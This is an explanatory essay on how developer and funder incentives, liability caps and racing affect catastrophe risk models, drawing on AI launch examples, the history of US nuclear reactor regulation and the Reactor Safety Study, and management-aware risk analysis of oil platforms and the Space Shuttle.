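# Developer and funder incentives in risk models of transformative technology

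## Where incentives enter a risk model

A risk model is an explicit account, in numbers or scenarios, of how harm could occur and how likely it is. Engineers build risk models for reactors and aircraft, insurers for floods, and a growing number of researchers for advanced AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which traces the causal steps from a source of harm to the harm itself, and risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps.

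A transformative technology is one that can change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The developer is the organisation that builds the technology and decides when and how to release it. The funder is whoever pays for the work, such as shareholders, lenders, governments or philanthropists. Both respond to incentives. An incentive is the difference a choice makes to what the chooser gains or loses. For example, a company that would earn the same from releasing a product in March as in September has no financial incentive to hurry.

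Incentives shape four of the developer's decisions: which technology to build, when to build it, how carefully to build it, and how to deploy it, for instance to a few customers first or to everyone at once. In a risk model that starts with a given system going on sale in a given year, all four decisions are already fixed.

### A launch worth $5 billion

Take a developer with a finished AI system that has some chance of causing a catastrophe. The figures are invented. Launching now, rather than waiting, brings the developer $5 billion. In a catastrophe it loses its whole value of $500 billion, and it cannot lose more than that. If p is the chance of catastrophe, a developer that cares only about money launches whenever

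p × $500 billion < $5 billion, that is, whenever p is below 1%.

Customers and the wider economy would gain $20 billion from the launch, bringing the total benefit to $25 billion, and a catastrophe would cost everyone together $50 trillion. For everyone together, the launch breaks even at a 0.05% chance of catastrophe (25 divided by 50,000). The $20 billion of benefit and $49.5 trillion of harm that fall on people other than the developer are externalities. Because the developer collects a fifth of the gain but bears only a hundredth of the loss, its break-even chance is twenty times as high, at 1%. It therefore launches when the chance is 0.5%, although the total expected loss is $250 billion and the total gain is $25 billion.

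In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how liability affects people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all a court can collect. In Shavell's corporate example, an electric utility builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility has only $100 million to lose.

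The same cap weakens the incentive to take care. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that care, L the harm and y the injurer's assets. The efficient level of care minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral injurer that must pay for any accident up to the limit of its assets minimises x + p(x)y instead, so when y is far below L it spends much too little on care. Once the developer in the example has decided to launch, a precaution that cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $5 billion to the developer and $500 billion to society as a whole.

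The same calculation applies to design and deployment choices. Suppose a safer design would earn the developer $1 billion less and make no other difference to anyone. The developer prefers the riskier design unless it raises the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points, whereas an increase of more than 0.002 points is enough to make the safer design better for everyone together. Or suppose that releasing the technology only to a few selected customers would forgo two-fifths of all the gains. The developer accepts that loss only if the limited release cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.4 points, although a cut of more than 0.02 points would make it worthwhile for everyone together.

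The cap counts only money, which is a weakness in the example. Executives who would die in the catastrophe have more to lose than the company's value, and if they take that into account, their threshold is lower than 1%.

### Rivals

A rival gives the developer more reason to launch now. If the developer waits, it loses business worth $20 billion to the rival (this is separate from the $20 billion that customers gain). Launching now is therefore worth $25 billion more to the developer than waiting, and its threshold rises from 1% to 5%. The threshold for everyone combined does not rise, because the rival gains the business that the developer loses.

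When two developers are both in this position, each must consider the other's choice. The usual tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own. Suppose each launch carries a 3% chance of a catastrophe that would ruin both firms. Whatever the other firm does, launching improves a developer's position by $25 billion and adds about $15 billion to its expected loss. Both therefore launch, which is the only equilibrium. Each gains $5 billion but faces a combined risk of nearly 6%, or an expected loss of about $30 billion, so both are about $25 billion worse off than if both had waited.

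Above 5%, the same calculation makes waiting the equilibrium. Formal race models differ on whether a large enough danger restrains the racers. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it does not once the race is under way, because a catastrophe that affects every player equally appears on both sides of each player's comparison and cancels out.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest thing to an official statement of these problems. The series grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it, but it does not speak for any government or make policy recommendations. In its discussion of market failures, the report warns that companies may invest less in reducing risk than would be best for society.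 Many of the harms fall on third parties, and a company has less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, and governments that regard AI as strategically important may face the same trade-off when competing with other countries. Existing liability law may not correct these incentives, because responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

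Bengio and colleagues don't quantify any of this, and they hedge most of it. They add that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence so far on how well these work in the long run. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), stated more openly that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking and that the case rested on economic principles and studies of other fields. It also described an opposing incentive. A company can lose its users' trust through a risky release, and over a long horizon that loss could outweigh the pressure to release early. In the launch example with no rival, an expected $4 billion loss from reduced trust would leave a net gain of $1 billion and lower the developer's threshold from 1% to 0.2%.

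### Fixed input or modelled choice

Suppose researchers find a safety measure that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 8% to 4%, and an analyst wants to know how much good it does.

The analyst can treat the launch as a fixed input, which nothing else in the model can change. The system then launches either way, and the measure halves the risk from 8% to 4%. Alternatively, the analyst can treat the launch as a modelled choice, which the model derives from incentives and which changes with circumstances. With the rival in the market, the developer's risk threshold for launching is 5%. At 8% it would have waited, and its system would have posed no risk. Because the measure lowers the risk of launching to 4%, the developer launches. The measure has therefore raised the risk from the developer's system from 0 to 4%, which is an expected loss of $2 trillion against a gain of $25 billion.

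The reversal happens only because the threshold lies between the two figures. A measure that cuts the chance from 4% to 2% halves the risk in both models because the developer launches either way. A measure that cuts it from 12% to 6% reduces the risk by six percentage points in the first model but doesn't change it in the second, where the developer keeps waiting. A measure that brings the chance below 0.05% leaves people as a whole better off, even with the launch. The developer acts on the chance it believes in, so if the measure only appeared to work, the launch would go ahead at the full 8%.

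Most existing AI risk models are closer to the first treatment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describes the typical model as a snapshot of a likely line of attack against defenders whose behaviour the modeller has assumed. In reality, defenders adapt and attackers change tactics. Jackson and colleagues discuss misuse of AI, chiefly cyberattacks, but a developer who reconsiders a launch is adapting in the same way. They judge it technically feasible to model such responses, but doing so would add many more parameters and much more uncertainty.

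Even the launch example has this drawback. If the rival's threat is worth $10 billion instead of $20 billion, the developer's threshold is 3%, so it waits at 4% as it did at 8%, and the alarming result disappears. Jackson and colleagues offer the alternative of keeping the launch fixed and redoing the model often. That is reasonable for an analyst with no good evidence on what a rival is worth, but the analyst cannot then read the halved risk as a forecast.

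The example leaves out any benefits of the launch beyond the $25 billion, as well as the harm of waiting, such as the deaths of patients whom a new medicine would have reached in time. Including these could reverse its conclusion. If the launch were worth $2.5 trillion to everyone together, the break-even chance for everyone would be 5%, the same as the developer's, and a launch at 4% would be the right decision. If it were worth more, the developer would be too cautious. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), itself a model of racing developers, refers readers to Jones, to Acemoglu and Lensman and to Bostrom for these broader trade-offs.

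A single probability of catastrophe does not account for time spent waiting, so models that run over years use a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives about a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over ten years. If a race doubles the hazard to 2% but shortens the dangerous period to five years, the total chance is the same, so faster development does not by itself mean more risk. Touzet and colleagues, like Bengio and colleagues, use "hazard" in the safety-engineering sense of a source of possible harm, such as a dangerous capability, rather than a rate.

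### Funders

A developer needs money, and its funders may want different things than it does. The table puts several funders in the developer's place, with the rival still in the market. Gains and losses are for the whole of whatever the funder holds or cares about. The size of an investor's stake multiplies both equally, so it doesn't change the result.

| Funder | Gain counted | Loss counted | Break-even chance |
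|---|---|---|---|
| Investor in the developer only | $25 billion | $500 billion | 5% |
| Investor with equal stakes in the developer and its rival | $5 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5% |
| Investor with an equal stake in every listed company | $5 billion | $5 trillion | 0.1% |
| Government that wants its country to be first | $1 trillion | $20 trillion | 5% |
| Philanthropist who counts everyone's gains and losses | $25 billion | $50 trillion | 0.05% |

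An investor who invests only in the developer has the same threshold as the developer. Limited liability caps that investor's loss at the amount invested, however great the harm. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, stockholders are not personally liable for the corporation's debts unless its founding certificate provides otherwise or their own conduct makes them liable. Without limited liability, if the developer's owners had another $500 billion among them, the loss they counted would double and their threshold would halve, but it would still be far above 0.05%.

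There is good evidence that this protection changes how companies behave. In 1998 the US Supreme Court, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, narrowed the circumstances in which a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution. Some regional courts had previously held parents liable on broader grounds, so the ruling increased protection in those regions and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2019), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups. Over the next five years, the newly protected plants raised their ground emissions by roughly 5–9% relative to the rest, and pollution control within the production process fell by about 15–17%. Akey and Appel found no sign that higher output explained the rise in emissions. The effect was concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, where a clean-up bill was most likely to exceed the assets, which is consistent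 with Shavell's argument. However, industrial pollution is frequent and measurable, and the size of the effect may not carry over to a catastrophe that has never happened.

A diversified investor who owns equal parts of the developer and the rival gains nothing from the $20 billion that passes between them. If a catastrophe ruins both companies, this investor loses twice as much as someone with the same stake in the developer alone. Many AI investors hold stakes in competing developers. *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026; first published in the New York Times) reports that at least 95 investors have put money into both Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, although venture capital firms once considered it a conflict of interest to back direct competitors. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia hold stakes in both and also sell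 them computing services or chips, so they have a reason to want rapid growth that investors who only hold shares lack.

Some legal scholars go further and argue that an investor who owns a slice of the whole market should want every company in it to stop harming the others. The third row of the table assumes that listed companies would bear $5 trillion of the $50 trillion loss, which lowers the threshold to 0.1%. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), a study of index funds and climate change, gives two reasons to doubt that much restraint follows in practice. Index funds bear only a fraction of the social cost, and they have little say in most companies, which are private or have a controlling owner. An investor with the lower threshold may also have no power to impose it on the developer.

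Governments and philanthropists may want something other than profit, and this can raise or lower the threshold. The government in the table counts $20 trillion of losses to its own citizens, forty times what the developer counts, but it also values being first at $1 trillion, so its threshold is the same 5%. A philanthropist who counted everyone's losses would have a threshold of 0.05%. Actual funders are harder to classify. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Anthropic's investors include Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds and that its first backers came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that uses data and analysis to choose its causes. Those first backers bought shares, so they also stood to profit. According to one of Anthropic's investors, more than 20 venture capital firms had turned the company down.

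## Civil nuclear power: a funder that chose the design and commissioned the risk studies

The US government paid for most of the early work on nuclear power in America, and its funding strongly influenced which kind of reactor utilities bought. It also paid for the best-known studies of how dangerous those reactors were. Much of the money came through the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the wartime bomb programme in 1947. For two decades the AEC was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

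### How light water won

A reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away from the fuel. Most designs also need a moderator, which slows the neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. In a light-water reactor, ordinary water does both jobs. Engineers in the 1950s were also developing reactors that used graphite or heavy water as the moderator, and gas or liquid sodium as the coolant. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gas-cooled reactors seemed the most likely to dominate at the time.

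*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) uses increasing returns to explain why light water dominated instead. The more people use a technology, the better it becomes, and the more reason the next buyer has to choose it. Builders learn to make it more cheaply, and buyers learn what it costs and how well it runs, which makes it a safer purchase than an untried rival. If returns increase in this way, an early lead can allow even the worse technology to win.

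Light water got its early lead from the US Navy, which needed a reactor that would fit in a submarine and cared more about size than the price of electricity. The Navy used light water in its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*. The AEC then wanted a civilian power station quickly and turned to the team that already had a working design. According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, the station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, used the type of reactor that Westinghouse was building for submarines. The AEC also offered money and research support to companies that would build demonstration plants. In the 1960s Westinghouse and its competitor General Electric, hoping for later orders, sold complete light-water plants at fixed prices that turned out to be below cost. By the time other designs were ready for the market, light water had factories, trained engineers and an operating record.

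This can shut out a better design. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of the number of reactors built cuts the cost of the next one by 10%. The first reactor of design A costs 100, and the first of design B would cost 90. A military customer has already bought eight of design A, so the ninth costs about 72. A utility that compares 72 with 90 buys A, even though B would be 10% cheaper than A after the same number of reactors. B becomes the cheaper choice only after someone has bought four of them, at a total extra cost of about 34. No single utility wants to pay that, because most of the saving would go to later buyers (an externality), but a funder with a longer view could.

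The history is better evidence that light water had a head start than that a superior design lost. Cowan reports that engineers considered light water inferior, and the alternatives did have advantages. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium and refuel without shutting down. The graphite in a gas-cooled core heats up slowly if cooling fails, which gives operators more time. But the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) concludes that light-water reactors outperformed the others in the AEC's experimental and demonstration rounds. Light water entered those rounds with the benefit of the Navy's experience, however, and the AEC had eliminated the alternatives before they could compete commercially. Britain put its own public money into gas-cooled reactors, had long delays with the second generation, and later bought a light-water plant. This is evidence against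 the superiority of at least one rival, though nobody knows how any of them would have turned out with the same investment as light water.

The example also supports the cost part of the mechanism less well than it seems to. American reactors became more expensive as utilities ordered more of them, and the Department of Energy names rising construction costs and delays as a likely reason orders stopped after 1975. Light water's head start may have helped mainly by making the design seem better understood and by giving manufacturers a reason to sell it at a loss.

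### A cap on liability

Government money was not enough to bring private companies into nuclear power. The Congressional Research Service (2018) records that the companies argued from the beginning that both utilities and reactor suppliers would need limits on their liability for an accident. A manufacturer like General Electric earned most of its income from other products, and one bad accident could have bankrupted the whole company. Insurers had no record of losses from which to calculate a premium, a difficulty that insurers of AI now share. The nuclear insurers would together cover at most $60 million per accident.

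Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957. According to Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine critical of the industry, the Act limited the industry's liability to that $60 million and committed the government to pay up to $500 million more. Victims of an accident could therefore receive at most $560 million in total.

While considering the bill, Congress had asked for an estimate of how bad an accident could be, and Brookhaven National Laboratory supplied one in a study known as WASH-740. In the study's worst case, a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. Brookhaven estimated that this would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. The $560 million would have covered 8% of the property damage, and the industry's share of that sum would have covered less than 1%.

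The AEC polled experts on the likelihood of such an accident and settled on about one in a million per reactor per year, while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. At that rate, the expected property damage is $7,000 per reactor per year, which any utility could afford. But a company may refuse a very small chance of ruin even when the average loss is trivial, and the estimate of this chance came from a poll. The companies' need for the cap therefore doesn't quite show that they disbelieved the number, although critics infer that it does.

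The Act also weakened the incentive to take care, much as a shortage of assets does for Shavell's utility. Under Price-Anderson, even a rich company could ignore harm to the public above its insurance, and the insured harm affected it only through its premiums. The company still stood to lose a valuable reactor, but that gave it little reason to pay for precautions that protect only the neighbours, such as a stronger containment building.

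The law has changed considerably since then, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the present terms. Owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion, all from the industry. Congress decides what to do about any damage above that, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. The Act now runs to the end of 2065. WASH-740's $7 billion is roughly $80 billion in today's money, so the cap has risen from 8% of that damage to about a fifth, though today's reactors are also larger than the one Brookhaven studied.

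Sharing the bill gives each owner a financial reason to care how the others run their plants, but it is a weaker incentive for owners to take care with their own. After an accident that used up the whole fund, the owner of the failed reactor would contribute about $166 million, 1% of the total and the same as every other owner. No accident has yet required the shared fund. The most expensive, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which private insurance covered.

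Funders of nuclear power still want protection from accident liability, as the early industry did. In March 2026 Japan and the United States provisionally selected new small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama for $40 billion of Japanese investment, part of a deal to lower American tariffs. *担心被“追责” 日本对美核电投资陷僵局* (郭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua citing the Financial Times, said that the plan had stalled by July because the Japanese side feared liability for an accident. American officials had given spoken assurances that the Japanese funders would not be liable, but a binding written promise could take months or years.

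### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 WASH-740 helped the industry, because power companies cited its damage figures when they asked for the cap, but within a few years it had become an embarrassment. Wellock (2021) recounts this history from the archives in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. He wrote it as the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update. Reactors had grown, so the estimated consequences were worse, with perhaps 45,000 deaths in the worst case. The AEC tried to soften this with estimates of how unlikely such an accident was, but these differed so widely that its staff judged them useless. The AEC released the update only in 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue.

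By then the AEC had commissioned a new study from Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The AEC's general manager thought it would "bury" WASH-740. James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, resisted any estimate of consequences: "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." The AEC also told Congress that the study would inform its advice on renewing Price-Anderson. Rasmussen won the commissioners over in May 1973 with a rough estimate that the chance of a meltdown seriously harming people's health was one in a million.

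The final report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. It combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree gives the probability for each branch by working backwards from a safety system's failure to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. To take invented figures, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that path leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 years. Rasmussen's team added up the probabilities of these paths, then combined possible releases of radioactivity with weather and population data in 140,000 ways.

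The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors expected to be running by about 1980. It estimated that most melts would kill nobody. The worst accident it calculated would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards and do $14 billion of damage, with a chance of about one in a billion per reactor per year. The executive summary compared these risks with everyday ones. It rated an accident killing 1,000 people, with 100 reactors running, as likely as a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American city.

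The study covered only light-water reactors, on the grounds that other types would not matter in the United States that decade. The risk model therefore treated the funder's earlier choice of design as fixed, so its results could not show whether another type of reactor would have been safer. It also treated how well the owners ran their plants as largely fixed, whereas later analysts of oil platforms and the Space Shuttle included managers' decisions in their calculations.

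Complaints from Congress led the NRC to appoint a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the study an honest effort and its method sound. They could not say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margin of error was too narrow. They found that the data were thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the study dealt poorly with common causes, single events that disable several systems at once. Two pumps that each fail one time in 100 will both fail one time in 10,000 if the failures are independent. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a fire that stops both, they will both fail about one time in 900. The group also found that the study was too cautious in some ways, such as ignoring operators' ability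 to improvise during an accident.

Their harshest criticism was of the executive summary, which most readers relied on. They judged that it described the report poorly and played down both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty. Its comparison with meteors, for example, counted only early deaths. The antinuclear group CCNR lists 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years among the study's worst-case results, a total the summary omitted. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. In the same statement, which its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the NRC supported wider use of the method.

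### Did the sponsor lower the numbers?

One might suspect that a body that promotes a technology will produce low estimates of its risk. The AEC and its contractors produced several risk estimates over the years, and these can be compared using Wellock's history.

| Estimate | Event | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| AEC poll of experts, 1957 | Worst case in WASH-740 | 1 in 1 million |
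| Contractor's estimate for the 1960s update | Major accident | 1 in 500 |
| Second estimate for the same update | Major accident | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| Rasmussen's rough estimate, 1973 | Core melt with serious health effects | 1 in 1 million |
| Draft study, 1974 | Any core melt | 1 in 17,000 |
| Final study, 1975 | Any core melt | 1 in 20,000 |

Wellock's main evidence for the defence is the draft's estimate that the chance of a meltdown was one in 17,000. The commissioners who paid for the study had expected one in a million. Rasmussen's team also found that the main dangers were small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, rather than the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. The study had warned about the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island, where a stuck valve let cooling water escape and the operators misread what was happening.

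This defence covers only part of the study, because the only surprising result was how often cores would melt. Many core melts would harm no one. For accidents with ten or more early deaths, the final estimate was one in 3 million, close to what the sponsor had hoped for.

Two other defenders, both with an interest in the answer, argued that even the core-melt figure was too pessimistic. The AEC's own regulatory staff reviewed the 1974 draft and thought its accident probabilities were generally too high. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, responded to Lewis in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, arguing that the results could be too optimistic by a factor of four at most and were probably quite pessimistic.

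Operating experience allows a rough check of the estimate. A month before Three Mile Island, Hendrie (1979), in *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, put American experience at about 440 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that time was about 2%. If the true rate was four times the estimate, the chance was about 8%. The accident suggests that the estimate was too low, but a single event cannot show by how much, and it is no evidence that anyone understated the risk on purpose.

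The AEC's influence as sponsor is clearer in what it published and how it presented the risks. It held back the frightening update and, at Ramey's instigation, had the new study include a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones. That section became the executive summary that Lewis and colleagues condemned.

The problem continued after the NRC replaced the AEC. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* criticizes the NRC for letting plant owners calculate their own accident risks without minimum standards. The owners assumed, for instance, that workers made fewer mistakes than experience showed, and they reported very different risks for nearly identical plants. The differences alone show only that the estimates were unreliable, but the assumption about workers lowers them all.

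### Choosing the order in which technologies arrive

If funders influence which technology wins, they could use that influence to reduce risk. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that governments and other funders bring forward technologies that reduce risk and, where necessary, delay those that increase it. It distinguishes safety technologies, which make a dangerous technology itself less harmful, from defensive technologies, which protect people against it, and from substitutes, which provide the same benefit at less risk. For reactors, emergency cooling is a safety technology, iodine tablets for people living nearby are a defensive technology, and a safer reactor design would be a substitute.

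The order in which technologies arrive matters even if they all arrive eventually. Suppose a new technology carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, which a defence would cut to 0.1%. Over the first ten years, the chance of catastrophe is nearly 10% if the defence arrives ten years late, compared with about 1% if both arrive together.

One objection is that funders cannot tell in advance which path is safer. The AEC backed light water in the early 1950s, but according to Wellock, reviewers did not recognise until 1966 that a molten core in one of the new, larger reactors could break through the containment building. By then manufacturers were already selling such plants. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this problem is general, because nobody knows enough about a technology's effects until it has become expensive to change. Funders also have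 purposes of their own. Even if the Navy had foreseen how the design would perform in power stations, it might still have chosen it because it fitted in a submarine.

Supporters can reply that funders affect the order even unintentionally, as the Navy did, so ignoring this does not make them neutral. Much of the proposal also needs only modest foresight. A funder could see that research into meltdowns would be useful without knowing which reactor was best. The AEC still got this wrong when, after 1966, it moved its safety research away from the behaviour of molten cores and towards tests of emergency cooling, while an industry association insisted that work on extreme accidents was unnecessary.

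Substitutes are harder because the funder has to compare designs. It can delay the choice by funding several until it knows more. In the example of designs A and B, that means paying the extra 34 for the first four reactors of design B, and losing that money if B turns out to be no better than A.

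## Managers' incentives in accident analysis: oil platforms and the Space Shuttle

Rasmussen's team estimated how often a reactor's valves would stick, but not how much that rate would rise if managers cut the maintenance budget. From about 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, and several co-authors extended this kind of calculation to the people who run a dangerous system and the managers who set their pay and deadlines.

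### Adding managers to the calculation

Rasmussen's method of combining the chances of successive events is called probabilistic risk analysis. The National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* uses the example of a ship that loses engine power, drifts aground and spills oil. With invented figures, if the engine fails on one voyage in 1,000, one drifting ship in ten runs aground, and one grounding in five causes a spill, then a spill occurs once in 50,000 voyages.

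This calculation treats engine failure as a property of the engine. Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, add two further levels. SAM stands for system, action and management. The chance that the engine fails depends on what the ship's engineers do, and what they do depends on the incentives, training and procedures that managers give them. For a management policy m and the possible actions a,

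P(spill | m) = Σₐ P(a | m) × P(engine fails | a) × P(grounding | engine fails) × P(spill | grounding).

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum covers every action the engineer might take.

Suppose the engineer either does all the maintenance or skips some of it to sail on time. The engine fails on one voyage in 1,000 after full maintenance and on one in 100 when the engineer skips some. Engineers skip maintenance before 5% of voyages when their pay doesn't depend on punctuality, and before 30% when managers pay a bonus for sailing on time. Without the bonus, the chance of engine failure is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1%, or 0.145%. With the bonus it is 0.37%. The other two probabilities stay the same, so the bonus raises the frequency of spills from about one in 34,000 voyages to one in 14,000.

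Murphy and Paté-Cornell offer three alternative models of how the engineer decides. In the rational model, the engineer weighs the bonus against the risk of a breakdown or a penalty and picks the better option. In the bounded-rationality model, the engineer has limited time and information and settles for an option that seems good enough. In the rule-based model, the engineer follows whatever rule seems to fit the situation. A separate model covers execution, because someone who intends to do the job properly may still do it badly. All of them produce probabilities, since managers can't be sure what a particular engineer will do.

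SAM therefore models the engineer's action as a choice but still treats the bonus as a fixed input, so it can show how a bonus affects the risk but not why managers offered it.

### Platforms, tiles and foam

Some of the applications came before the general method. In *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety*, Paté-Cornell (1990) studied offshore platforms with steel frames and included the chance of organisational errors in the risk calculation. An owner who wants a safer frame can add steel or check the design more thoroughly. Paté-Cornell estimated that a better design review would achieve the same reliability as adding steel, for about a hundredth of the cost. An analysis of only steel and waves would miss this option because it assumes that the designers made no mistakes. The estimates were coarse, but even if the ratio was too favourable by a factor of ten, the review would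 still cost only about a tenth as much as the steel.

In July 1988 a fire on the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha killed 167 people. In *Learning from the Piper Alpha Accident*, Paté-Cornell (1993) traced the technical failures to the decisions behind them, and those decisions to the organisation. She attributed the fire to "an accumulation of errors and questionable decisions", most of which had organisational causes. One cause was financial pressure on the production side of the business, which led to poor inspection and maintenance. The public inquiry also found that staff knowingly disregarded the permit system, which was meant to stop anyone from starting equipment that others were still repairing.

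A study of one disaster can't show how much the pressure raised the chance of a fire. An analyst would also have to count any platforms that were under the same pressure but never burned.

The Space Shuttle's heat shield allowed a more detailed calculation. Its tiles protected the aluminium skin from the heat of re-entry, and technicians inspected and replaced them between flights. In *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1994) divided the surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each: that a tile would come off, that its neighbours would follow, that heat would burn through the exposed skin, and that the burn would disable something vital underneath. They found that 15% of the tiles carried about 85% of the risk, so the average tile in that group was about 32 times as dangerous as the average tile outside it. Some of the most dangerous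 tiles were not in the hottest areas, so temperature alone would have been a poor guide to maintenance.

Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck recommended inspecting the bonds of the critical tiles and reinforcing the insulation on the external fuel tank and boosters, which could break off and hit them. They calculated that such improvements could cut the chance of a tile-caused accident by about 70%. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, put the tiles' share of the Shuttle's total risk at about a tenth, so the total would fall by about 7%. Different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles, and nobody established the link between the two until a chemical analysis of the cavity left by a missing tile.

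In 2003, foam from the tank hit the wing of the Shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven. The foam struck a carbon panel on the wing's edge rather than a tile, so the 70% figure didn't cover this accident, although firmer insulation would have reduced the risk to both. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* found that the Shuttle's safety staff often accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do it. The Board also described intense pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by a fixed date.

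### When a contractor cuts a corner

Garber and Paté-Cornell (2012), in *Shortcuts in Complex Engineering Systems*, also treat the managers' policy as a choice. In their principal-agent model, a principal, such as a space agency, delegates a task to an agent, such as a contractor, that has interests of its own. The contractor knows how hard it has worked, whether it is behind schedule and whether it has skipped a test, while the agency sees only the finished product and whatever its inspectors find. A probabilistic risk analysis estimates the danger from shortcuts, and the principal then chooses the payments, penalties and inspections that serve it best. They conclude that illicit shortcuts depend closely on the incentives and on how much effort the agent makes from the beginning to stay on schedule.

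A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A contractor earns a $2 million bonus for delivering on time. If it falls behind, it can deliver late and lose the bonus, or skip a test and deliver on time. If an inspection catches it, it loses the bonus and pays a $3 million penalty. With a chance q of inspection, skipping the test is worth

(1 − q) × $2 million − q × $3 million,

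which is positive when q is below 40%. An inspection rate just above 40% therefore makes lateness the better choice. Limited liability weakens the penalty. If the contractor could pay only $1 million, the agency would have to inspect more than two-thirds of the time. A risk-averse contractor would need fewer inspections, because skipping the test is a gamble and delivering late is not.

Inspections also give the contractor a reason to do more work at the start. Suppose $300,000 of extra early work cuts its chance of falling behind from 50% to 20%. Without inspections, the contractor has no reason to pay for this work, because it can always skip the test and collect the bonus. With enough inspections, falling behind costs it $2 million, so the early work saves it $600,000 on average.

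For the agency, a skipped test adds one percentage point to the chance of a failure costing $500 million, a late delivery costs $4 million, and an inspection costs $500,000. Without inspections, the agency pays the $2 million bonus every time and expects to lose $2.5 million from failures, a total of $4.5 million. With inspections, it expects to pay $1.6 million in bonuses, $800,000 for delays and $200,000 for inspectors, a total of $2.6 million. But if outsiders bear $400 million of the harm from a failure, the agency's cost without inspections drops to $2.5 million, so it saves money by tolerating the shortcuts.

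*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) finds that regular inspections are best when the agent's effort mainly brings success sooner, and random ones are best when it mainly prevents breakdowns. Safety work is closer to the second case.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

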